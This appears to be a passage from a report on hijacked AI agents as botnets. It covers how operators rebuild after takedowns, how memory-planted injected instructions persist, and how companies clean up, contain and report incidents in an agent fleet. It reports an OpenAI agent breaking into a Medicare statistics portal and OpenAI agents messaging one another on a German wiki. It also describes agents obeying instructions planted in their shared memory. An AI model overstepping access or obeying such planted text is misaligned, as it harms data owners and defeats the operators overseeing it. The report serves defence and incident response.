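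On 23 March 2026 the criminal told the agent to move the system to a new server, and six minutes later the server was running. At first none of the bots reconnected, and the agent worked out that the old server was still receiving part of the traffic. All the bots were back two hours and 40 minutes after the first instruction, a total that includes a break the criminal took. Over the month covered by the logs, the criminal wrote 11% of the text and the agent wrote the rest.

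TrendAI concludes that takedowns still work but matter less when attackers can rebuild faster than defenders respond. This is surely right for a seizure that takes only the server, which achieves very little if the operator can recover in an afternoon and investigators need weeks to get a warrant.

But this was a planned move, and nobody was trying to stop it. The bots could reach the new server because the criminal still controlled the address through which they connected. If police had taken that address too, the agent could have built a working new server, but the bots would have had no way to connect to it. The text file restores the control software but not the connection to captured machines, and it can't recapture them. An operator with only eight computers might recapture them by hand, but one with a million would have to start recruiting machines again.

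Half of the attack services that returned after the December 2022 seizures did so within a day, before coding agents were any good. Their operators had experience and spare domains. Now a beginner can recover as quickly and send other people the instructions in a single message. An arrest therefore achieves less than it used to, because other people still have the knowledge.

The criminal also relied on a coding agent from Google, a company that police could ask for help. The agent did most of what it was told but refused to write a program that would spread by itself, so the criminal gave up on that and moved on to other tasks. Having the account closed would have hurt the criminal more than losing a server, at least until the criminal found another account or model.

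### Who could cut off hijacked agents

An operator of hijacked agents may not need a server. Rehberger's ChatGPT bot took its instructions from a page on GitHub, and an operator can post another page in seconds. But the weak point is the same as at the dental clinic. Hijacked agents keep checking the location given in their stored instructions, so a new page doesn't help the operator until the agents have its address.

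Several companies could break the connection, each in a different place:

| Who | What they could do | What they couldn't do |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Stop serving the agent, or filter out an order for all its customers at once | Reach agents that run on another company's model or on one the owner hosts |
| Maker of the agent software | Fix the flaw that lets attackers in; for agents it runs itself, fix it for everybody | Make owners install an update on their own computers |
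| Add-on marketplace | Remove a malicious skill, so that no more agents download it | Necessarily remove copies already installed, or stop captures by email or web page |
| Website or hosting company that holds the orders | Remove the page or disconnect the server | Stop the operator from posting elsewhere |
| Hosting company that runs the agent | Shut down the rented computer | Reach agents on laptops and office machines |

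The website and the model provider can free agents that the operator already has. The software maker and the marketplace can stop the operator from capturing more. A takedown needs both. In the rule for replacing lost bots, where an operator loses a share c of its agents each week and captures r new ones, freeing all of them at once sets the count to zero but changes neither c nor r. After t weeks the operator has

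N(t) = (r/c)(1 − (1 − c)ᵗ)

agents again. With the invented figures used earlier (500 captures and a 20% loss each week), a botnet of 2,500 agents would be back to 1,220 after three weeks and about 2,230 after ten. If the takedown also halved the captures, the botnet would never get above 1,250.

The companies would have to agree on the sequence of steps. If a website deletes the operator's page as soon as someone reports it, the model provider may have no copy of the instructions to search for, and the operator will know that someone is looking. It would be better for the website to save the page and its visitor records first, and for the provider to identify the affected accounts, so that both could act within the same hour. This is much less work than the Conficker group faced with 110 domain endings. But the companies have to know whom to call, and competing model providers would have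 to tell one another about their customers' security problems.

Microsoft has already taken legal action against LLMjacking. In December 2024 it sued a group it calls Storm-2139, again in a federal court in Virginia. The group had collected Microsoft customers' exposed login details, used them to reach AI models on Microsoft's cloud, and sold that access along with instructions for producing harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the scheme, and Microsoft revoked the group's access and strengthened its safeguards. In February 2025 Microsoft named four members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and reported that people connected with the group had begun blaming one another.

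The case shows that a model provider can collect the evidence, sue and cut off access without waiting for police. Resale of stolen model access has continued, however, and Pillar Security and Google have both described it happening on a large scale since then.

Hijacked agents would be a harder problem for a provider than stolen keys. Storm-2139 used stolen keys in its own software, so Microsoft could cut off its access by replacing the customers' keys. A hijacked agent runs in its owner's software with its owner's key, so a replacement key would go to the same agent, which would keep reading the attacker's instructions.

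### When the owner hosts the model

None of this works on an agent that runs on an open model its owner has downloaded. The developer has no account to close and can't recall the copies or even see who has one. If the developer releases a safer version, it helps only the owners who choose to install it.

That removes only the first row of the table. A website can still delete the orders, a marketplace can remove a skill, and the maker of the agent software can offer a fix. Internet providers can block a command server, as Lumen did with Aisuru's. Much as with the four botnets of March 2026, defenders could cut the channel but would have to rely on a very large number of owners to repair the machines.

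A recent case involving television boxes suggests how a takedown of hijacked agents might turn out. Videostrong, a Chinese manufacturer, sold many models of the boxes with a backdoor, which criminals used for advertising fraud and for relaying traffic. The Hacker News reports that Google took legal action to remove the botnet's domains and servers, along with the domains of more than a dozen malware families that had got in through the same backdoor. The backdoor is still on the boxes, and the owners cannot remove it. People who host their own models are better placed, because they can delete the agent and reinstall it.

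An operator who wanted to survive takedowns would do best to hijack self-hosted agents, if enough of them have useful accounts and tools. For now, the agents with the most valuable accounts probably run on commercial models, whose providers can intervene.

### Harm to innocent owners

Cutting off an agent harms its owner, even if the agent was hijacked. A person who uses the agent to sort email will be annoyed, but a small firm whose agent answers customers or books appointments could lose a day's income and may not know why.

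The diagnosis will also often be wrong. In the earlier example of 100,000 agents, a provider that suspended every agent the first test flagged would cut off 999 healthy agents along with 95 hijacked ones. The second test catches 90% of hijacked agents, so if the provider suspended only agents that both tests flagged, it would cut off about 86 of those 95 and 10 healthy ones, assuming the tests are independent. That is far more defensible, though it leaves about nine more hijacked agents running.

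Domain takedowns have hurt bystanders before. In June 2014 Microsoft took over 22 domains from No-IP, a company that gives home computers and small servers a fixed name, because criminals were using some of the names. Microsoft meant to let legitimate traffic through, but its systems could not handle it, and millions of legitimate addresses stopped working. It returned the domains within days. In 2013, Nadji and colleagues had suggested that defenders estimate such damage in advance by counting the extra look-ups that a broader takedown would block. For 3322.org, blocking every domain that shared a server with the malicious ones would have stopped up to 20.9 million more look-ups a day. That figure is the worst case, since some of those domains were also malicious.

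Leaving a hijacked agent running also does harm, mostly to its owner and the people the owner writes to. So a provider should look at what the agent is doing before judging whether suspension is cautious or reckless. If the orders come from one page, the provider can block its agents from reading that page and let them keep working. If that isn't enough, it could stop the hijacked agent from sending messages or spending money until the owner has checked the agent. Suspending the whole account makes sense when an agent is attacking others or leaking data and the provider has no narrower way to stop it.

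The owner of a suspended agent would have less protection than the target of an ordinary takedown, because a seizure needs a judge's approval, whereas a provider can usually suspend an account under its own terms of service. Court approval has weaknesses too. Nadji and colleagues point out that the court orders they studied were sealed, and that the one for 3322.org allowed Microsoft to add domains later without asking the court again. They proposed a quick, inexpensive procedure run by independent arbitrators, like the one that settles trademark disputes over domain names. A similar procedure might suit suspended agents if it could produce a decision within hours, because an owner who waits a month will probably have replaced the agent.

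## Cleaning up captured machines and agents

A takedown cuts an operator off from a botnet but usually leaves the malware on every machine. The bots keep trying to make contact, and the flaw that let the malware in stays open. If the operator finds a way to reconnect, they regain the botnet without having to infect any new machines. In September 2026 authorities in four countries seized domains linked to Sality, one of the peer-to-peer botnets that Rossow and colleagues had judged hard to disrupt. Sality had been infecting devices for 23 years, mostly without their owners' knowledge, officials said in *Russian Malicious Software Operation Dismantled, Feds in LA Say* (2026). Seizing a domain does not notify those owners or remove the malware from their computers.

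### Conficker after six years

Conficker provides the best long-term evidence on clean-up because its operators had abandoned it. The worm kept spreading by itself until about the end of 2010, after which the number of infected machines depended mainly on how quickly people cleaned or replaced them. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) compared 62 countries using sinkhole records from February 2009 to September 2014. Nearly a million machines were still infected at the end of that period, although Microsoft had patched the flaw Conficker first exploited by the time the worm appeared in 2008.

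From its peak, the botnet shrank by a roughly constant percentage each week:

bots(t) = H e^(−γ(t − p))

Here H is the number of bots at the peak, p is the week of the peak and γ is the weekly rate of decline. In the median country γ was 0.009, a decline of 1 − e^(−0.009 × 52), or about 37%, a year. At that rate it takes about 77 weeks to clean half the machines. The decline was 23% a year in the slowest countries and more than 50% in the fastest.

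Some of this decline probably came from people throwing away old computers. But in many countries Conficker disappeared more slowly than Windows XP and Vista, the main systems it could infect. The owners of infected computers therefore seem to have been slower than average to upgrade.

Germany, Japan, Australia and a few other countries had set up national centres that sent reports of infections to internet providers, which were supposed to contact their customers. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker declined faster there (p = 0.54). So few countries had centres that the comparison could have missed a modest benefit. The providers may also have ignored Conficker because it no longer had an operator. That would have been a mistake, because 15% of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in Conficker's sinkhole. The overlap was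 still 6% when they compared the two day by day, which reduces errors from changing addresses.

Software piracy and a country's level of digital development together explained 78% of the variation in how badly Conficker hit each country, after allowing for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. People with unlicensed copies often turn off updates for fear of losing the software. Asghari and colleagues conclude that automatic updates and clean-ups that require no action from the owner are among the strongest tools. The correlation supports this only indirectly, because it concerns how many computers were infected rather than how quickly the worm was removed.

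### Telling owners, and cutting them off

Internet providers can quarantine customers with infected devices as well as warn them. For *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) worked with a European provider that quarantined customers whose devices had Mirai. These customers could reach only 41 approved websites, and trying to visit any other site took them to a page explaining the infection. They could leave quarantine by filling in a form saying what they had done about the infection, asking the provider's staff for help, or waiting 30 days.

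The researchers randomly assigned 123 customers to quarantine, an email alone, or no notice for 14 days. They also followed three groups outside the experiment. They counted a customer as clean after 14 days only if the infection didn't reappear in the records over the next 21 days.

| Group | Randomly assigned? | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Yes | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
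| Email only | Yes | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | Yes | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Quarantine with an older, more technical message | No | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Customers of the provider's cheaper brand, no notice | No | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Business customers, no notice | No | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

Email notices made no detectable difference to cleanup rates. Only six of the 16 email recipients interviewed remembered reading the notice, while all 18 interviewees from the randomly assigned quarantine group had read theirs. The cleanup rate was 18 percentage points higher with quarantine than with no notice, but the groups were so small that the true difference could be anywhere from about 3 to 34 points.

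Owners could fix the problem without understanding it. About a third of quarantined customers ran antivirus software on a PC, which does nothing for an infected camera. But around 40% of quarantined customers unplugged a device, compared with 7.5% of those who got only an email.

Of the 97 customers quarantined before the experiment, five were infected again in the following five months. This is surprisingly few, because when the researchers restarted seven vulnerable devices in a laboratory and reconnected them, six were reinfected with Mirai within an average of 48 minutes or less. Çetin and colleagues found no satisfactory explanation for the difference. The low reinfection rate among customers is also hard to reconcile with the idea that constant reinfection kept Mirai large.

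Switching a device off removes Mirai, which at least partly explains why the clean-up rate was high even without any notice. Business customers probably leave their equipment on, which would explain their slower recovery. Çetin and colleagues expect lower clean-up rates for malware that survives restarts.

Quarantine also costs money. About half of the quarantined customers called the help desk, and some who ran small businesses from home lost income. Few providers use quarantine, because they pay for it and risk losing customers, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

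### Removing malware from a distance

Police can also remove malware without waiting for the owner. After the takeover of Emotet's servers in January 2021, police outside the United States replaced the malware on them with their own file. Infected computers downloaded it as a normal update, and it cut them off from the operators, according to Nextgov's *Justice Notches Major Win with Global Botnet Takedown* (2021). BornCity's *Emotet Malware has been automatically uninstalled on April 25, 2021* describes how the file then removed Emotet's services and start-up entry on that date, in an operation led by Germany's federal police. The file was not designed to remove other malware.

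The Justice Department says police had gained lawful access to the servers, and over 45,000 of the infected computers appeared to be in the United States. Lawful access to a server is a clearer basis for changing what is on that server than for changing computers in homes and offices around the world.

Seven countries took part in the operation that removed Qakbot in 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*.

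The best-documented cleanup is that of PlugX, malware that Chinese state-backed hackers used for spying. Researchers at Sekoia gained control of one of its command servers in 2023 and found that they could order the malware to delete itself. The FBI tested the command and found that it didn't collect the owners' files or affect anything else on the computer. The Justice Department reports that the FBI used nine warrants to delete PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks between August 2024 and 3 January 2025. American courts have authorised similar operations before. For the operation against Snake, a Russian spying tool, the Justice Department cites a search warrant that allowed remote access to the victims' computers.

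Other governments were more hesitant to remove PlugX. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*, 34 countries asked for records of infected networks, 22 were interested in removing the malware and ten went ahead. Sekoia's system sent 59,475 removal orders to 5,539 addresses, an average of nearly 11 each. Some computers may have shared an address, and others may have been reinfected by USB drives, which PlugX uses to spread and which the campaign's main method didn't clean.

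Remote removal rarely reaches every infected system. In November 2026 authorities deleted Gootloader, malware that helped ransomware gangs get into networks, from over 100 servers, but it had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018. The Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) says the Shadowserver Foundation, a security nonprofit, was helping to find infected systems and notify victims. If those notices are ordinary emails, Çetin and colleagues' results suggest that many owners won't act on them.

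### Changing people's computers without asking

The obvious objection is that the state is altering private property without the owner's consent. The FBI did not tell owners before it deleted PlugX, because the hackers might have adapted, according to TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers*. It notified them afterwards through their internet providers. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025) argued that only an emergency could justify this, and that malware active for years was not an emergency. Another replied that the alternative under discussion would have left the computer infected and disabled every device in the house.

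A stronger reply is that someone else can take over an abandoned botnet. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) reports that Sekoia took over the address of the botnet's server for $7, and it gives the risk of someone else reusing the botnet as a reason to disinfect it. The Conficker case also suggests that many of the botnet's computers would have stayed infected for years if cleanup had been left to their owners.

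These replies justify the PlugX operation well, because a judge approved it, the FBI had tested it and the order covered only the removal of the malware. They would not justify every change police might want to make. In April 2026 the FBI went further and changed settings on home and office routers that Russian military intelligence had been using to steal passwords. iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* reports that the owners did not know beforehand either. They could undo the changes with a factory reset, and the Justice Department still told them to update their routers or replace old ones.

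A 2026 German draft law, explained in a Bundestag document, would give federal police a more explicit power to read, delete and alter data on computer systems to avert danger from cyberattacks.

### Hosted and self-hosted agents

When a company hosts an AI agent and its memory, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, it can repair the software for everyone at once. It could also search the agents' stored memories for the attacker's text, so customers wouldn't have to do anything. Because the company controls the software, the prediction that hosted agents will be quick to clean once it has a fix is well supported. Producing the fix may still take months, as it did after Radware's report.

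An agent on its owner's computer is more like a home router. The owner has to learn about the problem, install the fix and find the attacker's instructions. Nobody seems to have measured how fast owners clean such agents, so a prediction that they will stay hijacked for years, as Conficker's machines did, rests on analogy.

The analogy may be too pessimistic. People who set up their own agent probably know more about computers than most camera owners, and they pay more attention to how they use it. They also seem to abandon software quickly. The number of exposed OpenClaw panels apparently fell by more than a third in three months, while Conficker infections took about a year to fall that much. But closing a panel doesn't necessarily remove an attacker's instructions. Restarting a device removes Mirai, whereas AgentWorm's instructions survived every restart in the tests.

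The clean-up rate strongly affects how large an operator's botnet can grow. In the earlier example, capturing 500 agents a week and losing 20% of the total each week held the botnet at 2,500 agents. If agents dropped out only as fast as owners got rid of Conficker, just under 1% a week, the same capture rate would keep the botnet growing for years towards about 56,000.

Model providers could quarantine a hijacked agent by pausing it until its owner answers a notice, which would probably work better than emailing the owner. This would also work for agents that run on the owner's computer but call a commercial model. If the owner hosts the model too, only the owner's employer or internet provider could impose a quarantine, and it would first have to detect the hijacking.

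Police would find agents harder to clean remotely than computers infected with the PlugX malware. The FBI could delete PlugX without reading anyone's files, but an agent's memory mixes the attacker's text with the owner's notes, so anyone looking for the attacker's text has to read the notes too.

### What a reset leaves behind

Resetting an agent means erasing its memory and restoring its original settings. This should remove any instructions stored there, but it doesn't affect what the attacker has taken or changed elsewhere.

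If the agent has leaked a mailbox password, the owner has to change it and end any open sessions. This applies to hosted agents too. OpenAI can repair ChatGPT and disconnect it from a mailbox, but it can't change the customer's password at another company.

Agents in a fleet may also share a memory. If it contains the attacker's instructions, a reset agent may read them during its next task and be hijacked again, much as a restarted camera can be reinfected with Mirai. Resetting the agents would achieve little until someone cleaned the memory. A planted note may look like any other note about how the company works, so the safest course is to restore a copy from before the attack. That requires knowing when the attack began, and the company loses whatever its agents have legitimately learned since.

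Finally, a reset doesn't remove any conventional bot that the agent has installed on the computer. Antivirus software might remove the bot but leave the agent's instructions in place, and the agent could then reinstall it. This risk mostly applies to agents that can run programs on their owner's computer, including coding assistants whose models run in the cloud.

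## Incident response for an agent fleet

An agent fleet is all the agents one organisation runs, with their shared memory, tools and credentials. An owner can reset one agent in an afternoon, but a company with hundreds has to decide which to stop, which to reset, in what order and whom to tell, usually while customers are waiting. Security teams call this work incident response, and they do much of it beforehand by preparing records, spare copies and a list of people who can make decisions at night.

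### Standards and advice

NIST's general guidance on incident response is SP 800-61 Revision 3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). It groups the work under six headings. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, such as setting policy, finding out what systems the organisation has and putting safeguards in place. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself.

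The 2012 edition treated incidents as occasional jobs that a specialist team could usually finish in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so Nelson and colleagues also give roles to managers, lawyers, press officers and suppliers. The new edition leaves out detailed technical instructions because they change too fast for a single document. It advises checking backups for tampering before restoring them, but doesn't explain how to check an agent's memory.

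The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS Open, published its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* in 2025. The framework recommends different emergency measures for different systems, such as resetting an assistant's memory or disabling an agent's tools. It also tells investigators to make copies for evidence before they contain an attack.

Security staff with no background in AI can start with OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025). Much of its clean-up advice concerns model files and training data. That advice is less useful for hijacked agents, because prompt injection leaves the model unchanged and a company that rents its model from a provider has no model files to check.

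CoSAI's framework includes a sample playbook (a prepared list of steps) for attacks on an agent's memory. The team suspends access to the altered part of the memory, isolates the session, and sends analysts a copy of the memory and the logs. If the analysts confirm the attack, the team deletes or relabels the bad entries, resets the agent if necessary, and records the incident. These steps are sensible for one agent, but for a fleet the playbook lacks steps for finding other agents that read the same memory, replacing credentials, and testing agents before they return to work. Elsewhere in the framework, CoSAI recommends new keys and testing, but someone working from the playbook alone could miss both.

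Almost all of this guidance is voluntary. Organisations outside the US government can choose whether to follow NIST's guidance, and the CoSAI and OWASP documents are not binding on anyone. The legal requirements come mainly from notification laws and contracts.

Experiments support a few individual points. The AgentWorm tests, for example, showed that restarting an agent doesn't clean it. CoSAI tells companies to test their own plans with quarterly discussion exercises and timed response drills. The best order for the steps in a large fleet is still mostly a matter of judgment, carried over from incident response on ordinary computers.

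### What a fleet needs before an attack

A company can't stop an agent it doesn't know about. CoSAI recommends an inventory that records each system's owner, data, risks and importance. For agents, it would also help to record which memory each one reads and which credentials it holds. The owner's name matters because asking that person is often the quickest way to tell whether an odd action is malicious. An agent missing from the inventory might keep running through the clean-up and then write the attacker's instructions back into shared memory.

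Investigators also need logs, because a model seldom gives exactly the same answer twice and running an agent again won't reliably show what it did. CoSAI's list of things to record includes the time, the account that acted, the prompt, the response, the model version, the documents retrieved and the tool calls. When agents share a memory, the most valuable record is which notes each agent loaded, since nothing else shows which agents read the attacker's text. Stored prompts create a privacy risk, which OWASP also raises, so the company has to limit who can read them.

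The company should keep its own copy of the logs. In November 2025, OpenAI split one of its services into smaller ones and left out a setting, so some customers' audit logs stopped recording certain events. A second fault had disrupted the monitoring, and there was no alarm for a drop in log entries. OpenAI found the problem only when customers reported it in February 2026. A company that relied on those logs could have investigated an attack from that winter and found no trace of it, without knowing that records were missing.

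Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to write down who may disconnect or shut down systems. Otherwise an analyst who finds a hijacked agent at night may spend hours looking for someone willing to approve the decision. The off switch has to work from outside the agent, because a hijacked model may ignore an instruction to stop. It also has to cancel the timer that would wake the agent half an hour later. The company needs a switch for each agent as well as one for the whole fleet, because staff who can only shut down the whole fleet will hesitate to act on a single doubtful alert.

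Each agent should have its own credentials. If 400 agents share a login, the company can't cut off one without cutting off all of them, and it can't tell from its logs which agent did what. But if each agent has its own login for five accounts, the fleet has 2,000 credentials, far too many to replace by hand in a day, so the company needs software that can revoke and reissue them in bulk.

To restore an agent, the company needs a copy of the agent's memory and settings from before the attack. It is seldom clear at first when the attack began, so the company should keep several dated copies where the agents can't change them. If the company keeps daily copies for only a week and finds an altered note ten days after the change, every copy will contain the altered note.

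Finally, the company needs a named contact at its model provider who will answer quickly. Nelson and colleagues point out that a service provider may notice an attack before its customers do, and recommend a contract that says who shares what information and whether the provider may shut things off without asking. CoSAI makes providers responsible for the model and its servers, and customers responsible for managing prompts and detecting incidents. A provider may therefore leave it to the customer to discover a hijacking.

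### A worked example with 400 agents

Suppose an insurance company runs 400 agents that answer customers, check invoices and write reports. All of them can read and add to a shared memory of notes about how the company works. On Monday at 9:00 one agent reads a malicious email and saves a note that sends any agent that obeys it to an outside web page for orders. (All the details and numbers in this example are invented.)

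**Detect.** On Thursday at 10:00 the company's software raises an alert because an invoicing agent keeps visiting a page unrelated to invoices. Most such alerts are false, so an analyst pauses only that agent and reads its records. By 10:20 the analyst has found the page's address in a shared note that nobody at the company wrote.

**Isolate.** Any of the 400 agents could have read the note, so at 10:25 the manager on duty pauses them all, cancels their timers and makes the shared memory read-only. The manager doesn't shut the agents down, because that could erase current conversations that exist only in the running programs.

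Over the next half hour the team preserves evidence by copying the shared memory with its change history, the logs, and each agent's settings and current conversation. It notes who made each copy and when. It also saves the page as the agents received it and asks the model provider to keep its own records.

**Revoking credentials.** An attacker who has already copied a password can still use it after the agent is paused. The team doesn't yet know which agents obeyed the note, so it revokes all 2,000 credentials and ends any open sessions. This interrupts no further work because the agents are already stopped.

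**Finding the exposed agents.** According to the logs, 230 agents had loaded the altered note since Monday. Another 30 had not loaded it but had loaded notes that those 230 wrote afterward, any of which might repeat the attacker's instructions. That makes 260 exposed agents.

| What the logs show | Agents | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Never loaded the altered note or anything written by an exposed agent | 140 | Returns them to work first, with the restored memory and new credentials |
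| Exposed, but never visited the attacker's page | 170 | Resets and tests them |
| Visited the page, with no suspicious action afterwards | 55 | Resets and tests them, and checks their computers for new programs |
| Visited the page and then did things nobody at the company had asked for | 35 | Rebuilds them on clean computers and works out what data they sent |

**Restore.** The team checks that Sunday night's copy of the shared memory doesn't contain the note, then restores from it. Since that copy was made, the fleet has written 4,000 new notes, about ten per agent. The 1,400 written by the 140 unexposed agents can probably go back in. Someone has to review the other 2,600 or throw them away. Throwing them away is quicker but loses about three days of what those agents learned.

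**Test.** The team runs the reset agents in a closed environment with dummy credentials and gives them ordinary tasks. It watches for any attempt to reach the attacker's page, whether or not the attempt does harm. A hijacked agent can pass such a test by luck. If it acts on the attacker's instructions in a share q of its tasks, and the tasks are independent, the chance that it behaves normally through k tasks is

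(1 − q)ᵏ

Yang and colleagues measured attack success rates of about 12% with one kind of memory. At that rate, a hijacked agent would pass ten test tasks 28% of the time, and the response team would need 36 tasks to bring this down to 1%. At 3%, the lowest rate Yang and colleagues found, the team would need 152 tasks. Behavioural tests alone are therefore a weak check on the agents that obey the attacker least often, so the team also has to search each agent's memory and settings for the attacker's text.

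**Reconnect.** The team reconnects the 140 unexposed agents at 16:00 on Thursday with new credentials. The rest follow in batches over the next few days, starting with those that never visited the page. The team blocks the page and monitors the whole fleet more closely than usual.

**Notification.** The 35 agents that obeyed had sent out documents about 1,200 customers. The company tells those customers, the regulator, the model provider and the website that hosts the page. If the law allows 72 hours from discovery, the report to the regulator is due on Sunday morning, before the tests are finished. The company will have to send an incomplete report and correct it later.

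### Wiping or reconnecting too early

Suppose that at 10:25 someone had erased the shared memory instead of locking it. That would have removed the attacker's note, but also the evidence of what it said and which agent wrote it. If the logs refer to notes only by number, the company could no longer tell the 260 agents that had loaded the note from the 140 that hadn't, so it would have to reset and test all 400. It might also be unable to tell customers whether their documents had been sent outside the company. A hurried reader of CoSAI could easily make this mistake, because one table lists resetting the memory as an emergency measure and mentions copying the evidence only further down.

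Suppose the company does everything else properly but returns the agents to work at 16:00 on Thursday with their old credentials, which it replaces at noon on Friday. For those 20 hours, anyone who copied a mailbox password can still log in without needing an agent. The intruder can read the mail, including messages about the investigation, and send the agents new instructions from an address inside the company. If an agent saves those instructions to the shared memory, the company has to start the recovery over, and Thursday's restored copy is no longer safe to use.

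### Whether to stop every agent

Stopping the whole fleet is expensive, and sometimes it's the wrong choice. One way to decide is to compare the harm an agent might do with the value of its work. The company should stop the agent if

p × h > v

where p is the probability that the agent is hijacked, h is the harm it would do per hour if it were, and v is what its work is worth per hour. If an agent's work is worth $50 an hour and a hijacked one does $2,000 of damage an hour, the company should stop any agent with more than a 2.5% chance of being hijacked.

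At 10:25 on Thursday the insurer knows that the attacker's note is in a memory that every agent can read. Even a cautious guess that 10% of the agents are obeying it is well above the 2.5% threshold, so stopping all 400 is right. Stopping them costs $20,000 an hour, or about $112,000 by 16:00. By then the insurer has learned from its logs that 140 agents never encountered the attacker's text, so their chance of being hijacked is probably now below the threshold. Keeping them idle would cost another $7,000 an hour, which a company without those logs would have to pay.

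The company can also leave agents running with fewer permissions. If they can't send messages, spend money or open outside websites, a hijacked one might do only $200 of damage an hour, and the threshold rises to 25% if their work keeps its full value. An agent that writes internal reports would lose little under these limits, but one that answers customers would be nearly useless.

The harm from stopping an agent isn't always best measured in money. If an agent sorts urgent messages for a hospital, people have to be ready to take over before anyone stops it. Exercises that include the staff who depend on an agent are a good way to find such cases, since they may know better than the security team what would happen without it.

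Responders may also have reason to let some hijacked agents keep running so that investigators can watch the operator. Nelson and colleagues describe organisations that move an attacker into a sealed-off environment to gather evidence. They advise consulting lawyers first, and warn that delaying containment can be dangerous because the attacker may break into other systems. Few companies have the staff to do this safely with agents. A model provider or the police would usually be better placed, particularly if the same operator had hijacked other companies' agents.

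### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This was not a hijacking. The agent was OpenAI's own, running internally without the usual safeguards, and no outsider was giving it orders. Its task was to research medical spending. But the case is useful evidence of how slowly news of an agent's misbehaviour can travel, because the Australian government later released nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the sequence:

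| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data from the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a flaw | 88 |
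| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learn of the breach | 92 |

Most of the delay came before anyone noticed the breach. OpenAI found it while reviewing billions of past test and training runs, so it had kept the necessary records but apparently had no alarm that detected the break-in as it happened. OpenAI then took at least another 29 days to tell the agency.

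OpenAI sent the warning to an address where members of the public can report security problems to Services Australia. Staff checked the address only once a day, and the warning sat unread for almost 36 hours. OpenAI could have avoided that wait by telephoning someone. Nelson and colleagues recommend that organisations have a way for outsiders to report incidents, and that they monitor it carefully.

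OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records, taken credentials or kept access. That may explain the lack of urgency, though Services Australia could not check those findings until it knew about the breach.

One case can't show how long a company would take to report hijacked agents. Most companies would probably find it harder than OpenAI did to search their agents' past activity, because they have fewer specialists and poorer records. They would also have more reason to hurry, since an outsider might still be controlling the agents.

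### Which reporting laws would apply

CoSAI lists the main American and European laws on reporting security incidents and says companies will need a lawyer to work out which ones apply. They depend on what data an incident exposed and what kind of organisation suffered it, so a hijacking would count only in some circumstances:

| Law | What it covers | When hijacked agents would probably count |
|---|---|---|
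| US state breach laws (all 50 states) and the EU's GDPR | Personal data | The agents exposed people's personal data |
| HIPAA (US) | Health records | A hospital's or health insurer's agents exposed patients' records |
| GLBA (US) | Financial privacy | A financial company's agents exposed customers' information |
| DORA (EU) | Financial institutions | The hijacking seriously disrupted the institution |
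| CIRCIA (US) and NIS2 (EU) | Critical infrastructure | The hijacking seriously disrupted an essential service |

The insurer in the example would almost certainly have to report the incident, because its agents sent out customers' documents. A furniture maker whose hijacked agents sent spam and ran up a bill with the model provider might not have to tell any authority. It could then choose whether to tell anyone else about the operator, even if the same operator controlled agents at a hundred other companies.

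Newer AI laws mostly place duties on model developers. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without undue delay. An EU code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report certain serious incidents. None of these rules was designed for companies that only run agents on another company's model.

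Even developers can be unsure what they have to report. The Next Web explains that when OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki with messages to one another, the incident didn't fit neatly into either of the code's two categories. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

Australia may go further. On 10 November 2026 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach. According to the wording quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for "agentic cyber incidents". This is weaker than the account in The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), which presents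 mandatory reporting as settled. "Agentic cyber incidents" could include hijacked agents, but the phrase leaves open whether the developer, the owner or both would have to report. The government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the Medicare delay, because such deadlines usually run from the day an organisation discovers an incident. A 15-day deadline starting on 12 August, for example, would have required OpenAI to report by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. It would not have shortened the 54 days before 12 August.

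Companies can also require a model provider, by contract, to tell a named person within hours if it sees signs that an outsider is directing the company's agents. In the insurer's case, the provider might have noticed on Tuesday that agents at several unrelated companies were receiving the same orders. A call that day would have warned the insurer two days before its own alert did.
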